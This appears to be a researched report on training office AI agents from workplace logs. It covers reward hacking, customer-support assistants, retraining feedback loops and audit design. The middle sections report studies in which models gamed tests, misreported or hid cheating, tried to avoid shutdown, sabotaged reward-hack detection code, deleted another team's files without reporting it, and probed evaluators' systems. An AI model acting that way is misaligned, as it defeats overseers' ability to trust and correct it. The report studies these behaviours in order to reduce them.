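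An agent trained to imitate a gamed log may learn to exploit false dates sooner, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the agent tries. If an agent enters a false date with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That chance is 1.6% if p is 0.001, but 81% if imitation has raised p to 0.1.

### Training on examples of gaming

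*Countdown-Code* comes closest to testing the first risk. It describes an exercise in which a model could either solve a math problem or tamper with the program that checked the answer, which let the researchers distinguish real solutions from false passes. They found that open models could learn to tamper by imitation when as little as 1% of the training examples contained tampering. A few falsified entries in a log could therefore affect an agent trained on it, although the study's examples showed an AI system manipulating a test, which is a more obvious kind of cheating than a wrong date in an appointment book.

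Learning to game small tasks may also make a model behave badly elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained four models on more than a thousand examples of harmless gaming in tasks such as writing poems and simple programs. The trained models also gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1, the largest OpenAI model they trained, also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, though the examples covered neither. The researchers called the evidence preliminary and said it needed confirmation with more realistic tasks and training methods.

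Some experiments find a narrower effect. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 invented programming answers that cheated by changing or skipping tests, or by hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment, but after looking for subtler problems, such as deception about using tools, the researchers concluded that reward hacking caused some misaligned behavior. The type of model also matters. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, cheating spread to new programming problems much more readily in models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

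### Training on documents about gaming

Workplace archives also contain messages about gaming targets. When a doctor at another VA hospital asked how the Phoenix VA had cut its waits for new patients, a Phoenix doctor wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" A model trained on such emails would learn about the practice even if its training data contained no falsified appointment records.

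In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on descriptions of reward hacking is enough to change its behavior. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they generated two sets of documents about Claude, the company's AI model. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, the other said that Claude never did it, and neither contained demonstrations. The researchers trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as listing as many high-value political donors as possible when only the number and wealth of the donors would count.

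| Share of answers judged to be reward hacking | Before | After documents saying Claude hacks | After documents saying Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku, a smaller model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The effect was modest, and one of the models showed no increase. The judging criteria were also loose. One, for example, was whether a description used "overly complex or pretentious language". More blatant cheating stayed rare. Haiku tried to overwrite the tests for a programming task in 0.09% of cases after training on the first set of documents, compared with 0.02% without them.

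Further training similar to what companies do before release reduced test overwriting to zero or nearly zero, but smaller effects sometimes remained. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to follow instructions, which left very little sign of reward-seeking, and then rewarded them for hacking. Models that had earlier trained on the documents about hacking showed much more reward-seeking afterward. A model that looks fine after imitation learning could therefore still be easier to corrupt with a bad reward.

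The researchers used 150 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about hacking, and most of the change came within the first 59 million. The percentages don't apply directly to an office archive, because the researchers' text was about the model itself, while emails about clerks in Phoenix are about other people, and any one company's archive would contain far less such text.

### Reward hacking that spread to other behavior

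MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the second risk in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks used in Anthropic's training, chosen because cheating worked on them. One way to cheat was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

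At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Standard safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. A company that tested such a model only by talking to it might miss the remaining misbehavior.

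When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to cheat against instructions also learns to break rules more generally, whereas a model with permission learns only to cheat on that task. Permission doesn't stop the model from gaming the score, so a scheduling agent trained this way could still enter false dates.

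The experiment shows that tasks from a real training program can produce this effect. It doesn't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often finished agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results for Claude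 and Grok.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread in scores suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But the tracker tests models as their developers release them. A company that trains one further on its own approval log or waiting list changes the model, so a low score is reassuring only about the model it started with.

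Models may also cheat more on harder tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model checked in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. An office agent could face a similarly impossible task if a manager demands 14-day waits from a clinic with no free slots for three months.

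Less evidence comes from everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and software labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 87 as faking a metric. Nobody verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the reports show which kinds of problems users complain about but not how often those problems occur.

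### How closely the experiments resemble office logs

Most of these experiments use programming tasks with a test the model can see and exploit. An office agent may have no test file to edit, but it often has permission to edit the field that managers count, which makes cheating easier. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a medical conversation in which a model earns part of its reward for flattering the user. This is closer to the situation of a support agent rewarded for high satisfaction scores.

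Cheating is easier to recognize in the imitation experiments than in office logs. An answer that skips a test clearly cheats, but a false desired date in the Phoenix log looks exactly like a true one, because some patients really did want the next open slot. A model that can't tell the difference would probably copy the false dates without learning anything general about cheating. If the wider misbehavior depends on the model recognizing that it is breaking a rule, as the permission experiment suggests, this part of the log should carry less risk of it, although patients would still wait just as long.

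The risk may be greater if the developer also trains on linked emails. From these, the model could learn that the dates were false, that managers wanted them that way and that pay depended on them. The emails would also include objections. One Phoenix analyst complained that "we're making them wait 6-20 weeks to create that appointment" and called it unethical. I know of no experiment that trains a model on a real gamed log, with or without the emails, so it is unclear whether the incentives or the objections would influence the model more.

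A company that wants to use its waiting list for training should worry more about rewarding an agent for short recorded waits than about a few false dates in the examples. The case for the first concern is stronger because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets old records, and agents already exploit flawed scoring in tests.

### Checking outcomes outside the log

The Phoenix inspectors found the true waits by searching patients' records for the earliest sign that they wanted care. The English survey asked patients how long they had waited. Both relied on evidence that the person recording the wait didn't control, and a developer can do the same when scoring an agent.

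Checking every case would be expensive, but a random sample can be enough to make gaming unprofitable. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each recorded wait of 14 days or less. If it enters honest dates, it earns the point 16% of the time, as in Phoenix in August 2013. If it enters a false date it always earns the point, unless an auditor compares the date with the phone system's record of the first call, in which case it loses P points instead. With auditors checking a share c of cases, a false date earns on average

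(1 − c) − cP

Honesty therefore earns a higher average reward when c, the share of cases checked, is greater than 0.84/(1 + P), where P is the penalty in points. Auditors must check more than 42% of cases if the penalty is 1 point, and more than 8.4% if it is 9 points. If they recognize only half of the false dates they check, they must check twice as many cases.

A penalty reduces only the cheating that auditors can detect, so training may push the agent toward tricks they miss. The phone record will also look good if patients go straight to the clinic because the line is always busy. Asking the agent whether it cheated can't replace an audit, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

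Bevan and Hood recommended audits, unpredictable monitoring and in-person visits. An agent's developer could also keep one outside measure that never affects the reward, such as a monthly call to 50 patients, because the measure would stop being useful if the agent were rewarded for it. If recorded waits fall but patients report no change, the developer should stop the training and look at individual cases.

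### Using several measures

Adding measures helps most when gaming one of them makes another look worse. Phoenix tracked how many days ahead each doctor's third free slot was, because the first two might only reflect cancellations. A doctor compared that figure with each colleague's backlog and noticed that one colleague seemed to have openings within a day or two despite a long backlog. Many of that colleague's 8 a.m. slots were going unused.

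The same doctor noticed a contradiction in the clinic's figures. Staff were supposed to use the electronic waiting list only when they couldn't offer a new patient an appointment within 90 days. More than 1,000 people were on it, yet half of new patients were apparently getting appointments within 14 days. An automatic check could catch inconsistencies like this before anyone trains on the data.

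But several measures can fail at once. Holding a request in a drawer keeps a slot free and delays the start of the recorded wait, so it improves both figures that Phoenix's director promoted. A third measure that started from the same appointment date would add little. England had about 50 kinds of targets, and hospitals still neglected work that wasn't measured, such as follow-up appointments for eye patients. Before adding another measure, a developer would do better to ask what an agent could neglect without affecting the existing ones.

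### Labeling or removing gamed records

A developer who knows which records staff gamed could label each record "gamed" or "honest" in the model's input, in the same way as labeling its source. Once the model is deployed, the developer would always use the "honest" label. This resembles telling a model during training that a shortcut is permitted, because the "gamed" label explains why the recorded action departs from the rules.

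The labels have to be fairly complete. Suppose a log has 1,000 appointments, 600 of them with false desired dates, and reviewers find 480 of those. The remaining 520 appointments are labeled "honest", but 120 of them, or 23%, still have false dates. The agent would enter false dates much less often than without labels, but still far too often for a clinic. Interviews may be the best way to find more of the false dates, since 30 people at Phoenix described their own practice when inspectors asked.

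A label in the text may also fail to have the intended effect. *Research note on negated reward hacking* cites work by Mayne and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on documents that called a claim false came to treat it as true. The note raises the question of whether descriptions of reward hacks marked as false would also teach the hacks. A developer should therefore test whether the trained agent behaves differently under the two labels before relying on them.

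Even if the gamed records are removed, a model can still learn to game targets from the records that remain. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes a model that became more prone to reward hacking after training on correct answers. Half of the reasoning attached to those answers mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. At a clinic, the equivalent would be deleting the false appointments but keeping years of messages about getting everyone's wait under 14 days. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

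Labels look least reliable when an agent searches old records while it works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The experiments covered work shared between agents, not archives of human work, but the two situations are similar enough that a company should remove records known to be gamed from any archive its agents can search. It can keep a separate copy for auditors.

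## Customer-support systems trained on operators' logs

Despite these problems, learning from logs can work well, and the best evidence comes from customer support. Customers' requests are frequent and similar, and most of the work happens in a chat window. Companies have trained systems on the chats and clicks of operators, the staff who answer customers. Some of these systems only advise operators, while others now finish cases without them.

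### An assistant trained on the best operators' chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies an AI assistant at a large American company that sells software to small businesses. The 5,172 operators, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant's developer trained the model further on past chats, labeled with outcomes such as whether the operator solved the problem and how long it took.

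The developer also gave more weight to chats by top performers, who tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution. In a hypothetical example, top performers write a fifth of the chats and ask a clarifying question first in 80% of them, while everyone else does so in 30% of theirs. A model that copies all the chats equally would ask first 40% of the time. If each chat by a top performer counts four times, the figure rises to 55% without anyone having to write a rule about when to ask.

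During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Operators could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. The assistant made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a topic.

The company introduced the assistant mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people could give the required training session, so operators on the same team started at different times. The researchers compared how each operator's performance changed after getting access with changes over the same months among operators who didn't have it. Managers chose who went first and may have favored stronger operators. But the gains were at least as large when the researchers used the date the team first got access instead of each operator's own date.

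With the assistant, operators solved 15% more problems per hour. The average chat was 3.7 minutes shorter, and customers asked for a manager about a quarter less often. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

The least skilled fifth of operators solved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. Operators with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in problems solved per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

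### Did the assistant spread unwritten skills?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on skilled operators' unwritten practices, which would explain why novices gained most. They also compared the operators' writing, using a similarity score where 1 means two texts have the same meaning. The score between low-skilled and high-skilled operators rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the assistant, and the low-skilled operators' writing changed more than the high-skilled operators' did. They call this evidence suggestive, since a change in customers' questions could also have changed what operators wrote.

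The best evidence comes from the assistant's outages, when operators who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they first got it, while those who had mostly ignored it did not. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but this result is hard to explain if operators were only pasting in suggestions.

It is less clear how much the extra weight on top performers helped, because the study compared the assistant with no assistant, not with one that weighted everyone's chats equally. The links to documents probably account for part of the gain. Time savings were largest for moderately rare problems, where an operator would otherwise have had to search for the answer.

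The outcome labels may also have had flaws. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical operator's pay, and some bonuses depended on the resolution rate. Operators therefore had a reason to count doubtful cases as solved, if they could. The satisfaction survey, a useful separate check, showed no average decline.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba that tracked whether customers came back with the same problem. Alibaba gave an assistant trained on its service chats and order details to a random half of 5,940 operators with less than a year's experience. Those operators identified problems 7.9% faster and got slightly better ratings, but their customers returned within three days just as often as the other operators' customers. The researchers point out that the company's rules on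 what operators could offer had not changed.

A developer who used customer ratings as a reward would therefore have recorded an improvement even though repeat contacts did not fall. The average also hid a decline among the best-rated fifth of operators, whose ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and whose repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. These operators spent more time away in other chats, which may have delayed their replies. Quality thus fell at both companies among the operators whose chats would normally make the best training examples.

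### T-Tech's three stages

The T-Tech system can also complete some support sessions alone. Borovkov and colleagues introduced it in three stages, which take about two weeks for a new procedure.

In the logging stage, software records operators at work, typically for a week or more. A fairly small language model then learns to predict their next action.

In the second stage, the model suggests actions and operators accept or correct them. This addresses a common weakness of imitation learning. Logs show the screens that operators reached, but after a wrong click the model may face a screen that no competent operator would have opened. It then has no example of how to recover, and one mistake leads to another. If a model had a 79% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would get ten steps right only 9% of the time. A correction gives the model an example of what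 to do on the screen where it went wrong.

In the third stage, the system can act without asking. A second model, called the critic, estimates the probability that an operator would accept a proposed action. The system carries out the action if

c(s, a) ≥ τ

where c is the critic's estimate for action a in situation s, and τ is the confidence threshold. Otherwise an operator takes over. T-Tech sets τ so that operators would accept at least a target share of the actions that pass, for example 90%. The critic checks only critical actions, not routine steps. At first a person still reviews the end of every session, and later the system can finish alone.

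The paper is inconsistent about whether a person must approve messages. In its description of the third stage, the system can send any message the critic approves, but the ethics statement requires a person's approval.

T-Tech tested the system by randomly assigning customers to different versions of its support service.

| Compared with | Customers in each group | Operator time per customer | Change |
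|---|---|---|---|
| Operators without AI | 15,500 | 227 → 139 seconds | −39% |
| A scripted chatbot backed by operators | 77,000 | 125 → 105 seconds | −16% |
| The same system, with a person confirming the end of each session | 17,000 | 188 → 150 seconds | −20% |

The paper gives the last change as −25%, but its times imply −20%. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Reviewers who did not know which version had handled a chat found no significant difference in quality.

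The 39% saving probably comes mainly from the sessions that needed no operator. If every customer had one session, the other 55% of sessions would have taken operators about 253 seconds each. This is longer than the original average, as one would expect if the system handled the easier cases. The 16% saving is more relevant for a company that already has a chatbot.

### Agreement with the log

In tests on past sessions, T-Tech's model chose the same type of command as the operator 79% of the time. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, did so 48% of the time with only a written prompt. When details such as which button to click also had to match, the scores were 65% and 33%.

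Like the trial at St George's, these tests measured agreement with people's past decisions, so a model lost marks for choosing a sensible but different procedure. The comparison is strong evidence that a general model can't predict one company's routines from a single prompt, but weak evidence about which model would serve customers better. A newer model with access to the company's manuals might narrow the gap.

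The average also hid poor results on difficult cases. A model trained only on 170,000 examples from the logs scored 71% on ordinary cases but 15% on cases where operators had corrected an earlier suggestion. The second score is low partly because that test contains only suggestions that operators had rejected. Adding 40,000 corrections to the training data raised it to 26% and left the ordinary score at 71%. A model trained on 40,000 log examples and the same number of corrections scored 59% on ordinary cases and 20% on corrected ones, so the additional log examples helped with difficult cases too.

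About 37% of rejections reflected operators' preferences or optional steps rather than mistakes by the model. Another 43% were due to errors by the model, such as trying to close a chat before finishing the required steps. In about 7%, the system could not see or do what was needed, for instance because the customer had sent a photo or the case required a phone call. The remaining 13% fitted no clear category.

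These mixed reasons make rejections hard to learn from. When the researchers trained the model to prefer the operator's action over the rejected one, its accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 76% to 70% or lower. They blame the noisy rejections, the unusual mix of cases, and a shortcut in which the model favored whichever command operators most often substituted.

Operators accepted 87% of suggested clicks and 92% of suggested transfers to a colleague, but only 51% of suggested messages. The evidence is therefore much stronger that the system can automate routine on-screen steps than that it can replace an operator's writing.

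### What the critic learns

The critic learns to predict whether operators will accept an action, but operators can accept wrong actions and reject correct ones. Suppose 1,000 actions pass the threshold and operators would accept 900 of them. Of the 100 they would reject, 37 are only matters of taste, which leaves 63 errors. If 45 of the accepted actions are wrong, the system makes 108 errors in total. If operators have been accepting suggestions by habit, as doctors and programmers sometimes do, the number of errors could be far higher while the acceptance rate stayed at 90%.

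Borovkov and colleagues classified the rejections but report no similar review of accepted suggestions, which could have shown how many errors operators let through.

The quality scores are a better check on the critic because they don't depend on whether an operator accepted a suggestion. Three trained reviewers scored each chat from 0 to 100 on the form T-Tech uses for its staff. With 400 chats a day from each group for a week, the test could detect an average difference of roughly 2 points, given the spread of scores T-Tech assumed.

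But the researchers did not publish the scores, and rare, serious errors can have little effect on an average. If 1% of customers got advice that lowered a chat's score by 60 points, the average would fall by only 0.6 points. A reviewer reading a chat also can't see whether the problem came back the next week. T-Tech monitors repeat contacts and customer satisfaction, but the paper gives no results for either. In the Alibaba experiment, ratings improved but repeat contacts didn't, which suggests that repeat contacts are worth publishing.

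Companies can collect more informative feedback than whether operators accept or reject a suggested reply. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 40 operators at Airbnb. Each operator compared two suggested replies, said whether they had used one and why, rated the documents behind it, and noted any missing information. They did this for about 11 cases a day and stayed about as productive as their colleagues.

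Training on the replies that operators clearly preferred raised a helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766, but the model's citations matched the right documents less often. When the developers kept only the preferred replies that operators had also used, citations matched the right documents more often than they had originally, and helpfulness still rose from 0.694 to 0.718. Whether operators used a reply therefore provided information that their stated preferences did not.

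The trial also offers a partial remedy for gaps in the logs. Operators could report a policy or unrecorded practice they had relied on that was missing from the system. These reports agreed with reviewers' judgments 76.5% of the time when operators wrote them during the case, compared with 63.9% when they wrote them afterward. A company that wants to record the reasons for decisions should therefore ask operators for them promptly.

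### Retraining on the system's own output

T-Tech regularly retrains its models on recent data because procedures and customers' questions change. The paper doesn't say whether the new training data includes sessions that the system completed alone, and both including and excluding them have drawbacks.

If the training logs include the system's own past decisions, the model partly copies itself. In a hypothetical example, operators waive a fee in 60% of similar cases. A system that always takes the most likely action waives it every time. If the system handles 45% of these cases, 78% of them will be recorded as waivers in the next log (0.45 × 100% + 0.55 × 60%), although no one changed the policy. A system that waived the fee at random 60% of the time would leave the figure at about 60%.

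Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the change. In an experiment with image classifiers, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that a bias toward labeling pictures as dogs grew faster when models had labeled more of the training data. Overall accuracy still improved, because the data set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures.

Leaving out the automated sessions avoids this copying, but the new data then has few human examples of routine cases. The critic also gets no feedback on the actions it approves, since no operator sees them, which is another case of selective labels. When monitoring shows a problem with a type of request, T-Tech returns that type to the suggestion stage. This provides new corrections, but only for problems that the monitoring detects.

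Having people choose which outputs to keep doesn't remove the risk. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proved that repeated retraining on the outputs people select pushes a model toward whatever the selectors prefer. Imagine a system that offers two replies drawn at random from a model, as likely to be short as detailed. When operators see one of each, they pick the short one 60% of the time, and the developer retrains the model on their choices. If p is the share of short replies, then

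new p = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

The share of short replies rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to 91% after eleven. This is an improvement if short replies help customers more, but a problem if operators choose them because they are quicker to read.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added the possibility that people come to prefer what the model shows them. They proved that an output with a large enough early lead can then crowd out all the others, but that mixing in enough outside data at each round prevents this. In the example with fixed preferences, if half of the training data came from operators who worked without suggestions and used both kinds of reply equally, the share of short replies would settle at about 55%. They tested their theory on image models and a small text model, so how quickly these effects would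 appear in a support system is unknown.

Outside data also becomes harder to find as operators get used to suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top operators followed the assistant more over time, even though the quality of their work had dipped slightly. The researchers worry that these operators will contribute fewer new solutions for later models to learn from. They saw no decline during the study, since operators who started later, with a more recent version of the assistant, gained about as much in their first month as earlier starters had. But the study covered only months of use.

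One precaution is to keep the logs from before automation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of how models degrade when they train on AI-generated data, reports that adding to the real data at each round works better than replacing it. T-Tech replaces its data sets after each business cycle. At Airbnb, retraining on old and new feedback together improved the precision of document retrieval by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with retraining on new feedback alone. Old chats may contain outdated procedures, so a developer would have to remove them or mark their dates.

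### Lessons from retraining hospital models

Hospitals have studied a related problem with models that predict which patients will get worse. These models are not AI agents, so applying the results to customer support is an inference. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined CHARTwatch, a warning system at a Toronto hospital. If doctors respond to a warning and the patient recovers, the record looks the same as a false alarm. The researchers estimated that each retraining on such records would lower a standard accuracy score by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. Removing the records of patients who had a warning and then stayed well may help.

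A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome that appears to confirm it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that wrongly labels a patient as dying. Doctors then stop trying to cure the patient, who dies. In their simulations, retraining on such outcomes made the model worse, even though its performance could look stable when measured against the recorded results. Similarly, a support system could learn to repeat its own useless answers if it is retrained on logs that count abandoned chats as complete.

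In the same simulations, people corrected a random half of the false alarms from a model with a 20% false alarm rate. That model held up better than one with a stricter threshold and a 10% rate that nobody corrected. Both started with about the same number of uncorrected errors, but random correction reached every kind of error, while the stricter threshold removed only borderline ones. This suggests that T-Tech could benefit from sending operators a random share of approved actions in addition to raising τ.

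### Why customer support suits this method

Customer support is better suited to training on logs than the other office work discussed so far. T-Tech's operators averaged less than four minutes per customer, so a week of logging could capture many examples of the same request. Unlike the clerks Suchman taped, they worked through a limited set of screens, so the software could record most of what they saw and did.

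People also caught many mistakes before they could harm anyone. Operators at all three companies that tested assistants could ignore a bad suggestion, and T-Tech's system handed doubtful actions back to its operators. T-Tech kept rare types of request in the suggestion stage because it had too few examples to trust the critic. An agent that approves large purchases would have fewer examples to learn from, and a bad decision might not be discovered until months after the money was spent.

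Neither Brynjolfsson and colleagues nor the T-Tech team measured what happens after years of retraining or reported whether their systems served some groups of customers worse than others. T-Tech could check for such differences with paired requests like Collier's at St George's, provided it makes an exception to the name masking it normally applies to training data. It could also call a random sample of customers from the automated sessions a month later to find out whether the sessions had helped.

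## Measuring the blind spots in workflow logs

T-Tech chose which support steps to automate by having operators test the model's suggestions. A company with no agent yet can roughly estimate which steps to automate from its event log alone, by measuring how often people met each situation and how consistently they responded. In March 2026, Biplab Pal and Santanu Bhattacharya's paper *The Stochastic Gap* applied this method to a large purchasing log.

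The log comes from a multinational paint and coatings company operating from the Netherlands. It covers about 60 subsidiaries, and the company released it with compliance questions for researchers to answer, according to van Dongen's *BPI Challenge 2019 Dataset*. Each case is one item on a purchase order, so an order for paint and ladders makes two cases. *BPI Challenge 2019* reports 251,734 cases from 76,349 orders, and the log contains about 1.6 million events. The median case has five events, but one has 990.

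### Counting decisions with few precedents

Pal and Bhattacharya treat every event except the last in a case as a decision, in which a person or a program is in some situation and takes a next step. They count how often each pair of situation and next step occurs. Blind mass is the share of decisions that fall in pairs with too few past examples to learn from:

blind mass = Σ N(s, a) · 1[N(s, a) < τ] / Σ N(s, a)

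N(s, a) is the number of times step a followed situation s, and τ is the smallest number of examples the developer will accept. The term in square brackets is 1 if N(s, a) is less than τ and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all pairs (s, a).

Suppose a log records decisions on 10,000 invoices. Clerks paid 8,500, queried 1,400 and returned 100. If τ is 1,000, only the returned invoices are too rare, and blind mass is 1%. Now the developer separates large invoices from small ones. The payments split into 5,000 and 3,500, which are both still common, but the queries split into 900 and 500. All the queries now count as rare, so blind mass rises to 15%, although the log hasn't changed.

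The same thing happened in the purchasing log.

| What defines a situation | Situations | Pairs | Decisions in pairs seen under 200 times | Under 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current step | 42 | 498 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Also the type of item and whether the invoice check depends on a goods receipt | 190 | 1,217 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Also the value, and whether a person or a program acted | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

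The 12.5% amounts to about 168,000 decisions. Blind mass is lower in the first row only because the count groups orders of different values together, so the lower figures are not a reason to prefer it. An agent that ignores value treats a €50 order and a €500,000 order alike. Splitting the log by day of the week would also raise blind mass, but the developer would learn nothing about risk.

A threshold of 1,000 is also demanding. With a threshold of 50, blind mass is 1.65% even at the finest level of detail. The paper's abstract mentions a rise in blind mass from 1.65% to 12.5% alongside the growth from 42 to 668 situations, but that rise comes from the higher threshold. The added detail raises blind mass from 3.2% to 12.5%.

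The strict counting probably overstates the problem for a language model in one respect, because the model can apply what it learned from a €900 order to one for €1,100. Pal and Bhattacharya expect the real problem to be larger, since an agent must also handle documents and conversations that their 668 situations leave out. Both points are reasonable, and the log doesn't show which effect is larger. Blind mass is best used to find the decisions that need testing.

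It also misses any pair that never occurred. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which develops the same kind of measure for other machine-learning systems, builds on Good–Turing estimation, a method from the 1950s. This method estimates the chance that the next decision will involve a new pair by dividing the number of pairs seen exactly once by the number of decisions. If 10,000 decisions include 20 such pairs, the chance is about 0.2%. The estimate assumes that future cases arrive in the same way as past ones, so it would fail if a company started sending its agent the requests that employees used to settle by phone.

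### How varied the next step is

A situation can be common and still be hard to learn from, because people responded to it in many different ways. Entropy measures this variety:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of times that step a came next. Entropy is 0 bits if the same step always follows, 1 bit if two steps follow equally often, and 3 bits if eight do.

Among the 42 activities, entropy was highest after a change to an order's approval, at 3.19 bits. This made the next step about as hard to guess as a choice among nine equally likely steps. Canceled goods receipts came second, at 2.96 bits. At the finest level of detail, the next step again varied most after an approval change, this time for certain high-value items. The log has 1,379 examples of this situation, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difficulty.

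The clerks may have used their judgment or followed a simple rule based on something the log omits, such as an email from the supplier. If they followed a rule, adding the missing detail to the log would lower the entropy. Otherwise, a developer would have to ask the clerks how they decide.

Low entropy doesn't make a step safe to automate. If a manager approves 97% of requests out of habit, that step has an entropy of only 0.19 bits and looks ideal for an agent.

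### Handing uncertain steps to a person

Pal and Bhattacharya combine these measures in a rule. The agent hands a step to a person if any of the following holds:

- the situation occurred fewer than 50 times in the log
- its entropy is above a chosen limit
- its value score is above 0.6

The value score runs from 0 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it rises quickly for fairly small sums. If the most expensive situation averaged €1 million, a score of 0.6 would correspond to about €4,000.

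With an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps could run unattended, but only 49.6% of whole cases could, because a case needs a person if even one step is uncertain. Lowering the limit to 1.5 bits reduces these shares to 53.3% of steps and 7.1% of cases.

The collapse comes from a few busy points in the process, such as recording a goods receipt or an invoice. In the most recent fifth of cases, 33 situations had an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits and met the other two conditions. They made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. A company choosing between the two limits is therefore mostly deciding whether to trust an agent in those 33 situations, and it could have experienced clerks review them one by one.

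### Testing the rule on later cases

The researchers then built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the remaining 50,347. Whenever the rule let it act, the agent chose the step that had most often come next in the earlier cases, rather than using a language model.

| Entropy limit | Agent's steps that matched the log | Cases with no handover and no mismatch | Handovers per case | Cases in which every step the agent took matched |
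|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 3.3% | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 63.7% | 16.1% | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 23.1% | 1.90 | 45.2% |

The last column counts every step handed to a person as correct. At 2 bits, 42.3% of the later cases needed no handover, and the agent matched the log throughout in 16.1%.

Based on the table, a company with 50,000 cases a year would have roughly 113,000 handovers at a limit of 2 bits and 151,000 at 1.5 bits. The stricter limit would give it 3,000 more cases without a mismatch, but require nearly 13 extra human decisions for each case gained. That may be worthwhile if a mistake means paying the wrong supplier, but probably not if it means sending a reminder twice.

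Small error rates add up over a case. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets six steps in a row right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). To get all six right 90% of the time, it would need to be more than 98% accurate on each step.

Real errors tend to cluster, so more cases match throughout than this formula predicts. If 63.7% of steps match and steps are independent, a five-step case would match throughout only about 10% of the time. However, 38% of the cases the simulated agent handled alone matched throughout. Many purchases follow a routine path, and a case that stays on it is easy from start to finish.

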